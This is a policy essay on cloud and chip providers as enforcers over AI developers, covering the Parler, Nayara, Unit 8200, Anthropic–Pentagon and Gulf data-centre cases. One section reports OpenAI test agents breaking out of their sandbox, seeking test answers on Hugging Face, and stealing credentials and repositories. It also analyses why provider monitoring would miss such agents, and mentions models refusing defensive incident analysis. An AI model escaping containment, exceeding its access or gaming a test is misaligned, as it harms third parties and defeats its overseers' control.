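Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, did little to moderate its users' posts. It claimed 15 million accounts and ran on Amazon Web Services. Its contract with Amazon included an acceptable use policy that barred harmful content. *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Amazon told Parler several times about posts that broke the policy. Parler did not deny it and replied that it was working on the problem.

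On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Twitter banned Trump two days later, and many of its users moved to Parler. Parler fell behind on reviewing about 26,000 posts that it admitted might encourage violence. Amazon, which hosted Parler, announced on 9 January that it would suspend the service, and Parler soon went offline. Amazon did not need to look inside Parler's servers for evidence because anyone with an account could read the posts.

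Parler sued at once. Its contract required Amazon to give 30 days' notice before terminating it, but allowed immediate termination whenever Amazon had the right to suspend the service. A breach of the acceptable use policy gave Amazon that right, so Amazon could avoid the notice period by accusing Parler of a breach. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found "dwindlingly slight" evidence for Parler's antitrust claim, according to SiliconANGLE's *Parler stays offline after judge blocks attempt to reinstate it on Amazon* (2021), and saw no public interest in making Amazon host incitement. Her ruling was preliminary, and Parler could continue the lawsuit.

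By then Parler had only a bare-bones site on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). It returned in February with another host. Goldman, a law professor, argued that Parler should never have depended on a single supplier. Following that advice would be expensive for a frontier developer, because keeping a second cluster of 20,000 chips in reserve would roughly double its hardware bill.

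The other contributor to Eric Goldman's blog thought the contract ruling felt unfair and doubted Amazon treated all its customers alike. Plenty of content that breaks such policies stays online, and he suspected Amazon acted when it did because of the news. Goldman also cites AT&T, which once secretly agreed to ignore a paying customer's spam despite its own policy, then cut the customer off when the agreement became public.

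### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, mainly because the Russian company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it. Microsoft suspended Nayara's e-mail, Teams accounts and cloud tools within about ten days. Nayara has more than 6,750 petrol pumps and, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity.

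Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, although nobody had complained about how Nayara used its software. To identify Nayara, Microsoft only had to compare its customers with a published list of sanctioned companies. Deciding what the law required was harder. EU sanctions bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries, but WorldECR found no American or Indian law that required the suspension. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, in a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

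Nayara also argued that Microsoft should have warned it first, and complained that it could not access its own data. The company moved its internal messages to Rediff, an Indian e-mail provider. Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* notes that Rediff could carry new messages but could not recover the e-mails and files that Microsoft held.

Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an urgent order. On 28 July the court called on Microsoft to respond, and Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the hearing. Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition, with permission to come back if the trouble recurred. No court decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services, although Nayara announced after they were restored that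 the court had decided in its favour.

The sanctions did not change between 28 and 30 July. Microsoft affirmed its commitment to customers in India and mentioned continuing talks with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Microsoft probably began with the most cautious reading of the law, as banks do when they drop whole classes of customer, and reconsidered once the suspension also created a legal risk in India.

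### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company had already reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry after employees raised concerns. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no breach. It conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

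After the newspaper's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a September message to employees, Smith explains that the reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages without opening the customer's files. They found support for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled the subscriptions concerned and continued its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity.

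Microsoft presumably had many of the same billing records in May. The records helped confirm an allegation, but on their own they had not led Microsoft to suspect a problem. Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes The Guardian's account that the unit, known as Unit 8200, appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft cut off its access. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. Microsoft discussed its decision with the ministry but described no right of appeal, and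 no court ruling followed.

Smith told employees that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that it could choose what to sell. In the same message, he said Microsoft had applied a principle against mass surveillance in every country for more than two decades. Applying such a principle worldwide is very close to private rule-making, although this customer could apparently take its data to a competitor.

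### What cloud contracts say about AI

The three largest providers place similar restrictions on how customers use AI. Microsoft requires customers to use human oversight and access controls, and forbids them to use its cloud and AI services to harm people or organisations. In 2025, Amazon's responsible AI policy barred uses such as intentional deception, unlawful tracking, and weapons that kill without human authorisation, while Google's generative AI policy barred uses such as malware and phishing. Google also restricted automated decisions made without human supervision if they could seriously damage people's rights.

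These policies mainly concern what customers do to other people with AI, especially with the ready-made models and tools that the clouds sell. A developer that rents bare chips to train its own model falls more under the general acceptable use policy, which forbids things like illegal activity and breaking into computers. The versions that the three companies published in 2025 don't set a compute threshold or require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before training or releasing a model. The largest developers negotiate their own contracts, which may go further but are mostly secret.

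A cloud provider acting only on its published terms would have a clear reason to suspend a developer that used its machines to attack somebody, but much less reason to suspend one that was carelessly training a very capable model. There is no public case comparable to Parler's in which a frontier developer lost access to compute on safety grounds. That is weak evidence about what happens in private, since a provider could slow or stop a job under a confidential contract without telling anyone else.

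### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out through flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages. They then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

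Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's incident report. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company closed the flaws, cancelled the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. When it disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

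OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity inside the company's network on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing for AI, was also involved. One of its customers had left an application open to the internet that would run anyone's code, and OpenAI's agents used it as a base for the attack. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* stresses that the agents never broke out of that customer's part of the system, but does not mention Modal detecting or stopping them. According to Fortune (2026), Reuters made Modal's role public; neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had named the company in the accounts they published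 on 28 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run used exposed credentials to set up a repository and a small relay for web traffic on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's network, and staff traced this to the same kind of test that later led to the attack. The staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it.

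OpenAI also made the decisions to stop. It blocked the test on 20 July and halted all training and use of the research model by 25 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company locked away the model's weights and delayed other frontier training runs. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it did not control the machines that ran them.

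OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, and in August they published 91 pages on how the agents had worked together. However, OpenAI had limited their investigation to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it did not cover the later decisions to stop the model.

The incident is a hard test of the idea that compute providers can act as enforcers. Records of chips and hours used would have shown a known customer running an ordinary test. The agents also obtained valid credentials for OpenAI's cloud account and used them to open parts of its network to the internet, so the cloud company would probably have taken their commands for OpenAI's own. Unusual outgoing traffic might have revealed the agents, but OpenAI could see that traffic too and had more context. A cloud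 provider would have been more useful after 20 July, if OpenAI had refused to stop.

Hugging Face was also refused service during the emergency. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they included real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. A smaller company without spare chips might not have had that option.

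### When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful use". On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department then had to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and contractors could not use them in defence work.

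Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell Claude through their clouds and also work for the military. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear at first how broadly the department would read its order. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to every customer except the department, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. Google and Amazon took the same position.

Digital Today reports that Amazon offered to help customers move their defence work to other models. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason to keep Claude on sale. Brian Delahunty, a vice president of engineering at Google, told Axios he had no plans to change how his team worked with Anthropic (*Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic*, 2026).

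The cloud companies therefore followed the government's instruction in defence work and changed nothing elsewhere. They did not take the kind of extra precaution that Microsoft had taken with Nayara and that chip sellers reportedly took with Chinese customers later that year. Claude was a popular product from an important partner, so dropping it would have cost them a lot. Some defence contractors were more cautious and told employees to switch to other models, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

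This only partly tested whose instruction prevails, because the order did not require the cloud companies to stop supplying Anthropic with compute. A lawful government order to stop would have forced them to choose between obeying it and a court battle with one of their largest customers.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company, finding that the first statute covered sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she also found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.

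On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this could count as "manipulating" a product even without bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged this ruling too, but defence contractors still had to comply with the ban.

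National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could also designate other American suppliers as supply-chain risks if their restrictions interfere with its operations. If Microsoft suspended services to a US military unit over mass surveillance, as it did with an Israeli unit, the Pentagon could argue that Microsoft had become such a risk. A cloud company may therefore have more freedom to enforce its terms against a foreign government than against its own.

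### What fair procedure would require

The appeals court rejected Anthropic's complaint about unfair procedure because the department had promptly told the company about the exclusion, given its reasons and allowed it to respond. The constitutional right to due process binds the US government but not private cloud companies, so a cloud customer has only the protections in its contract or in a statute. Parler's experience suggests that a contract written by the provider may offer little protection.

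Fair procedure would start with written rules that the customer could read before signing. The provider would then tell the customer which rule it thought they had broken, give its evidence, and hear their answer. It would also have to treat similar customers alike, including those in which it owns a stake. Nayara's case illustrates why customers should normally be able to retrieve their own files during a dispute.

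Advance notice is harder to give when the customer may be doing something dangerous. Unit 8200 apparently moved its recordings within days of the first newspaper report, long before Microsoft disabled anything. An AI developer that expected a suspension could copy its weights to another provider in much less time. In an emergency, the provider could reasonably suspend the account first and hear the customer's case within a few days.

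The cost of a mistaken suspension depends on what the provider stops. If it paused the earlier example of 20,000 chips for a week, the developer would lose

20,000 × 24 × 7 = 3.36 million chip-hours

This is about 8 per cent of the ninety-day run. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, it comes to $6.7 million, which the provider could repay if it was wrong. The developer could also resume training from a saved copy of the model. Stopping a finished model would also hurt the people who use it, so the provider should need stronger evidence and, where possible, give those users time to switch. The provider could also limit the harm by suspending only particular jobs or subscriptions, as Microsoft did in Israel.

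The right to retrieve files causes a special problem for AI because a developer's most valuable file is the model itself. A provider that hands over the weights of a dangerous model loses most of its power to contain it, but one that keeps them is holding property that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to create. As a compromise, the provider could seal the weights so that neither side can use them until an independent party decides what should happen to them.

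Whoever rules on cutting off a customer should not work for the provider, which may have invested in the developer or sell a rival model. A standing panel could rule instead, if neither side chose its members and it had to decide within days. Providers could agree to such a panel in their contracts, but they have little commercial reason to limit their own discretion, so creating one would probably take a law. Heim and colleagues wanted new legislation with an appeals procedure for the same kind of decision.

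People outside the contract also need a way to complain. The Palestinians whose calls were on Microsoft's servers had no contract with the company and probably did not know about the recordings. Microsoft's first review missed the problem, and the question was reopened only after a newspaper with inside sources reported on it. A formal complaints channel, with protection for employees who use it, would make enforcement depend less on journalists hearing about a case.

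## The Gulf data-centre agreements

Microsoft had to work out for itself whether European sanctions required it to suspend an Indian customer. In the United Arab Emirates, it tried to settle such questions in advance by consulting the American and Emirati governments, then signing an agreement with its local partner on how to protect American technology and screen the people using it.

### Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42

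G42 is an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a member of the royal family, so a deal with G42 is almost a deal with the state. American officials worried about G42's links to China. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, G42 told American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and divest from Chinese companies. Its promise to cut ties with Huawei made a deal with Microsoft possible.

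In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The companies also made what they call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement.

Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between two companies. In a later account of its business in the Emirates, Microsoft (2025) says the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and KYC checks. Microsoft consulted ministries in both countries and members of Congress from both parties, and changed the draft in response to their comments. It has not said that either government signed the agreement or accepted any duties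 under it.

The promise about KYC checks is hard to interpret because the American rule requiring them for cloud providers was still a proposal. The two companies must therefore have chosen a standard themselves, perhaps borrowing from the proposal or from the conditions of Microsoft's export licences.

Neither company has published the agreement. Outsiders don't know which customers it excludes, who audits it, whether the governments receive the audits, or what happens after a breach. "Binding" probably means each company can take the other to court or arbitration. Microsoft is well placed to notice a breach, because it has a seat on G42's board and runs much of G42's computing. But Microsoft would lose money if a public dispute damaged G42.

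The US government doesn't need a right to sue, because it can refuse Microsoft's next export licence for the Emirates if it thinks the companies have broken their promises. That threat is probably the companies' main reason to honour the agreement, and it gives Washington considerable influence over a contract it apparently did not sign.

### The May 2025 agreements

The two governments made their own agreement a year later, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (US Department of Commerce, 2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus of data centres, which G42 would build and run with several American companies. The first phase would be a 1-gigawatt data centre, now known as Stargate UAE. G42 is building it for OpenAI with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

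The computing power on the campus is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres. The two governments also promised to work together to improve checks on customers.

The announcement did not specify the number of chips or American companies' share. Reuters reported that month, citing anonymous sources, that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Neither government has publicly confirmed this split. It may understate the American share of actual use, since SemiAnalysis expected in *AI Arrives in the Middle East* that hyperscalers would use G42's chips as well as their own.

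In return, the Emirates agreed to invest in the United States. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would match in the United States what it built in the Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025).

Saudi Arabia's deal centred on Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Humain and Nvidia planned up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) estimates that this would take several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. The first order was for 18,000.

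### Chips approved and chips delivered

The public approvals were much smaller than these plans:

| Company | Approved for export | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the Emirates | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s under President Biden, and 60,400 more in September 2025 | The 21,500 had arrived by November 2025 |
| G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | No public count |
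| Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | A cloud using Nvidia's B300 chips had customers by September 2026 |

The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a TPP of 4,992. If Microsoft used TPP to convert its figures, its two sets of approvals together come to

81,900 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 25,800 H100s

The 35,000 chips are somewhat more than the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, and the GB300 is a much newer product, built around the B300. Under the BIS limit on remote access, 223 B300s count for as much as 758 H100s, so 35,000 B300s would equal about 119,000 H100s. The advantage in training would be smaller, because TPP fully counts the B300's speed on numbers with very few bits.

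Microsoft's second batch of chips had not shipped when the company announced the approval. Smith expected it to ship "in a matter of months" and said the chips would go into Microsoft's own data centres, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*.

Stargate UAE was due to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. In late October it was still unclear how far construction had got, and everything after the first gigawatt was only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the 200 megawatts were almost finished. It also quotes an executive of a state-owned AI company as saying that work never stopped during the war with Iran, though the company has an interest in reassuring investors.

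Humain signed a deal for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips in October 2026, with the first 6,000 due from the last quarter of the year. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) puts the power needed for all 27,000 at 84 megawatts, or about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power about 64,000 chips, nearly twice as many as G42 has approval for. OpenAI or Oracle might supply the remaining chips.

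The conditions on these chips are mostly secret. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for G42 and Humain and says BIS will monitor compliance. NDTV Profit reports that Bloomberg's sources would not describe the requirements.

G42 keeps its licensed chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of technical and compliance measures. Khaleej Times reports that G42 developed the framework and BIS approved it. If so, G42 wrote at least the first draft of the US government's controls on it. This is common in regulation and can work well, since G42 knows its data centres better than BIS does. But without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell how much BIS changed or whether the measures would stop a determined insider.

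### How the 2026 rules treat the Emirates

In July 2026 BIS replaced some of these individual licences with a list. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the terms. A licence is still necessary to send advanced AI chips to the Emirates, unless every final recipient and user is on the list. The list covers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
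- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42

This arrangement resembles the system of approved operators in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS named the companies instead of first publishing terms under which any operator could qualify.

BIS's approval of G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or BIS approves them again. BIS did not explain what becoming a US company involves. If it means moving their legal headquarters, the UAE would have to either let its leading AI company become American or keep asking Washington to renew its access to chips.

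The November 2026 rule keeps this requirement. According to Holland & Knight, it also keeps an exception for approved entities, presumably those on the July list. American companies therefore need licences in more cases in the UAE than in Malaysia or Singapore. A smaller American cloud company that isn't on the list could send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one for Abu Dhabi.

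Approval also doesn't exempt anyone from the limit on Chinese customers. BIS had already said in July that the list does not override its restrictions on particular uses and users, and it put the new data-centre control among those restrictions. Suppose G42 orders 10,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. The seller could normally ship to G42 without a licence, but it would need one for this order because 1,000 chips exceed the limit.

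### Challenging the conditions, or avoiding them

An Emirati company that is not on the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined", which seems fair, since applicants are not told what evidence would be enough. The July rule does not describe an appeal process.

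A customer that Microsoft or G42 turns away has even less information. The refusal might be based on an export licence, the assurance agreement or the provider's ordinary terms. The first two are secret, so the customer may never learn which rule it broke.

An Emirati start-up that Microsoft refuses would gain only a little by changing provider. It could try Amazon or Oracle, which have no known part in the assurance agreement, but both import their chips with BIS's approval and must obey the same limits on Chinese customers. To avoid American conditions altogether, the start-up would need a provider with Chinese chips, and G42, the largest local provider, has promised not to buy any.

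The Emirati government has more bargaining power than any customer. It has pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to NDTV Profit, and it can offer land and electricity that American companies struggle to find at home. It could also go back to Chinese suppliers, although it would then probably lose access to Nvidia's chips. This bargaining seems to have worked, because under the July rule government agencies can now buy those chips without a licence. But BIS issued the rule without seeking public comment, and could withdraw the privilege just as quickly under the same law.

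### What the Emirates gain and give up

Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the Emirates between 2023 and 2029. About $10.1 billion of this is capital spending, mostly on data centres, and much of that presumably pays for imported chips. Another $3.6 billion covers local operating expenses and the cost of goods sold, and the remaining $1.5 billion bought the stake in G42. Microsoft employs almost 1,000 people in the country, including contractors, and has promised to train a million people by the end of 2027. These are Microsoft's own figures. That is a small number of jobs for the money, but the country gets advanced AI models running on machines nearby, probably years sooner than it could have managed alone.

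The UAE has to supply a great deal of electricity in return. The National calculates that Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much power as all the country's data centres use now, and that the full campus would add demand equal to a quarter of national consumption.

Cruzes's distinction between legal and operational sovereignty makes the loss of control clearer. A Microsoft data centre in Abu Dhabi is subject to Emirati law. The police can enter it and the state utility can cut its power. But Microsoft's engineers decide which accounts stay open, and Microsoft needs the US government's approval for more chips. If an Emirati ministry ordered Microsoft to serve a customer that its export licence excluded, Microsoft would probably refuse, since disobeying the US government could cost it far more than losing its Emirati business. The UAE could seize the building, but it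 would then have to run the machines without Microsoft's help and could not expect replacements.

First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest, illustrates the problem on a smaller scale. It agreed to move its systems to Azure and protect its data with Core42's "sovereign controls platform", which also runs on Azure. The platform may keep the data in the country and limit who can read it, but it can't keep the bank's systems running if Microsoft suspends the account, as it did with Nayara's in India.

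Hosting American data centres has also brought military risks. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video the next month. Reuters reported in September, according to The National, that the Emirates was redesigning the 5-gigawatt campus as a network of smaller sites, with air defences and some facilities underground. The redesign will raise costs and could slow large training runs. Amazon and Microsoft can repair servers and move customers' data elsewhere, but they depend on the Emirati state and its allies for missile defence.

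### Saudi Arabia's state-owned alternative

Saudi Arabia has tried to keep more operational control by giving a state-owned company, Humain, its own cloud. Humain runs the machines and deals with the customers, so Saudi ministries don't have to go through a foreign cloud company to reach their data. It also avoids depending on one chip designer by using chips from Nvidia, Qualcomm and AMD, whose systems were running in the kingdom by August 2026. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that Humain's partners present this as a form of AI sovereignty. Humain has also agreed to develop AI with Mistral, a French company.

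This gives Humain some protection against Nvidia's rules, but much less against the US government, because all three chip designers are American. Like G42, Humain needed BIS's approval in November 2025, and it accepted unpublished security and reporting conditions. It has also publicly promised not to buy from Huawei.

Of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October expansion, 50 will serve an unnamed American customer rather than Saudi users. Humain will operate the machines, but it will probably have to negotiate the terms with a large customer that has its own obligations to Washington.

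## How concentration of compute strengthens and weakens the case

The three companies that design Humain's chips are all American, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes almost every leading AI chip. A customer can therefore have several options at one step of the supply chain and none at the next. Whether there are few enough cloud and chip companies to govern AI through them, or so few that their power is itself a problem, depends a good deal on which step one measures.

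### Chip design, manufacturing and cloud services

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of that capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. TSMC makes almost all the leading chips, including most of those that compete with Nvidia's.

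Cloud services are less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter of 2026, when companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud services. Amazon had 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. Oracle and Alibaba had 4 per cent each, and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, had 3. Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2 per cent each, and twelve other companies had about 1 per cent each.

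Economists often summarise such figures with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. Squaring gives the largest companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a hundred companies of equal size score 100. For cloud services the sum is

26² + 19² + 16² + (2 × 4²) + 3² + (3 × 2²) + (12 × 1²) = 1,358

The companies in this sum have 90 per cent of the market. The rest is split among companies with less than half a per cent each, which together could add at most 5 points. Seven companies of equal size would produce roughly the same total. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points, and the worldwide market for cloud services is well below that level.

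Amazon, Microsoft and Google contribute 1,293 of those points, down from 1,410 a year earlier, mainly because Amazon lost three percentage points of market share while the smaller Google gained three. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), their combined share rose from 61 to 63 per cent over the two years to late 2025. It has since fallen to about 61 per cent. Synergy attributes established companies' loss of share to neoclouds.

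### Who owns the AI chips, and who uses them

Google ranks third in cloud revenue but owns the most AI chip capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI calculates from the same data that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

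These figures aren't enough to calculate an exact index. If the other four companies split their 46 per cent evenly, the five would contribute 1,154 points, not counting other owners, so the index for chip ownership may be close to the one for cloud services. The two markets differ more in which companies lead. Meta is among the five largest owners of AI chips but has no cloud business.

Cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of who controls AI compute. Only about a third of it comes from services specific to AI, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), and the rest comes from things like storage and ordinary business software. Revenue also leaves out chips that a company uses itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google and Meta run much of their advertising and content recommendation on AI chips. Some chips may also generate cloud revenue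 for two companies. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, and Anthropic has 2 per cent of the cloud market even though it rents nearly all its hardware.

Ownership is the better guide to who could physically stop a training run. Cloud revenue says more about how many ordinary businesses a provider's decisions would affect. Neither measure shows how much compute goes to frontier AI, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates separately for December 2025:

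| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Own data centres |

These are mid-range estimates, and the figure for Google DeepMind could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The estimates total about 6.1 million, roughly a third of the world's AI compute. A scheme that monitored every AI chip would therefore spend most of its effort on chips that the leading developers don't use, although Epoch AI thinks these developers' share may grow much larger within a few years.

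### Which countries have AI compute

A government's control over its own compute can mean at least three things. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), distinguish how much compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They studied nine public cloud companies that together have about 70 per cent of the world market.

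According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, those companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, and 132 of those regions, across 33 countries, had AI chips. In nine of those countries, the chips were suitable only for running finished models. Brazil was the only country in South America with any regions that had AI chips, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The count covers public clouds, so it leaves out private clusters such as Meta's.

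It also gives a small region the same weight as a huge one. The United States had only 26 of the 132 regions, about a fifth, but Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 it had about three-quarters of the world's GPU-cluster performance. China had 15 per cent. The estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of AI compute is much lower, but it is based on chip sales, while the 15 per cent figure comes from a list of known clusters. The sales-based estimate also leaves out smuggled chips. One estimate puts those at more than 100,000 in 2024, which would still be less than 1 per cent of the world's total.

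At the second level, ownership, American companies reach well beyond American territory. They run 87 AI hubs worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, rising to 56 per cent by value among projects described as being for AI. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent by value. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36 per cent of the investment, so American companies operated three-quarters of the investment with a known operator (48 ÷ 64).

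Those figures are rough because data collection ended in 2024, public information on Chinese projects was thin, and investment is only a stand-in for computing power. The list of operators also includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and so has less control over individual AI developers.

Richardson and colleagues call the operators "jurisdictional hooks". International law lets a state regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, so the United States could order an American company operating a data center in Norway to cut off a customer. Unlike an export control, such an order could affect chips that arrived years ago. Norway could also claim jurisdiction over the data center.

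### What concentration makes easier

The five largest owners of AI chips are all American, so one American law could in principle cover 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. The regulator would need to inspect only a few companies, all with large compliance departments already. Having fewer providers also makes it easier for them to work together. If they had to compare customer lists in pairs to catch a developer splitting a project among them, five providers would need 10 comparisons and twenty would need 190.

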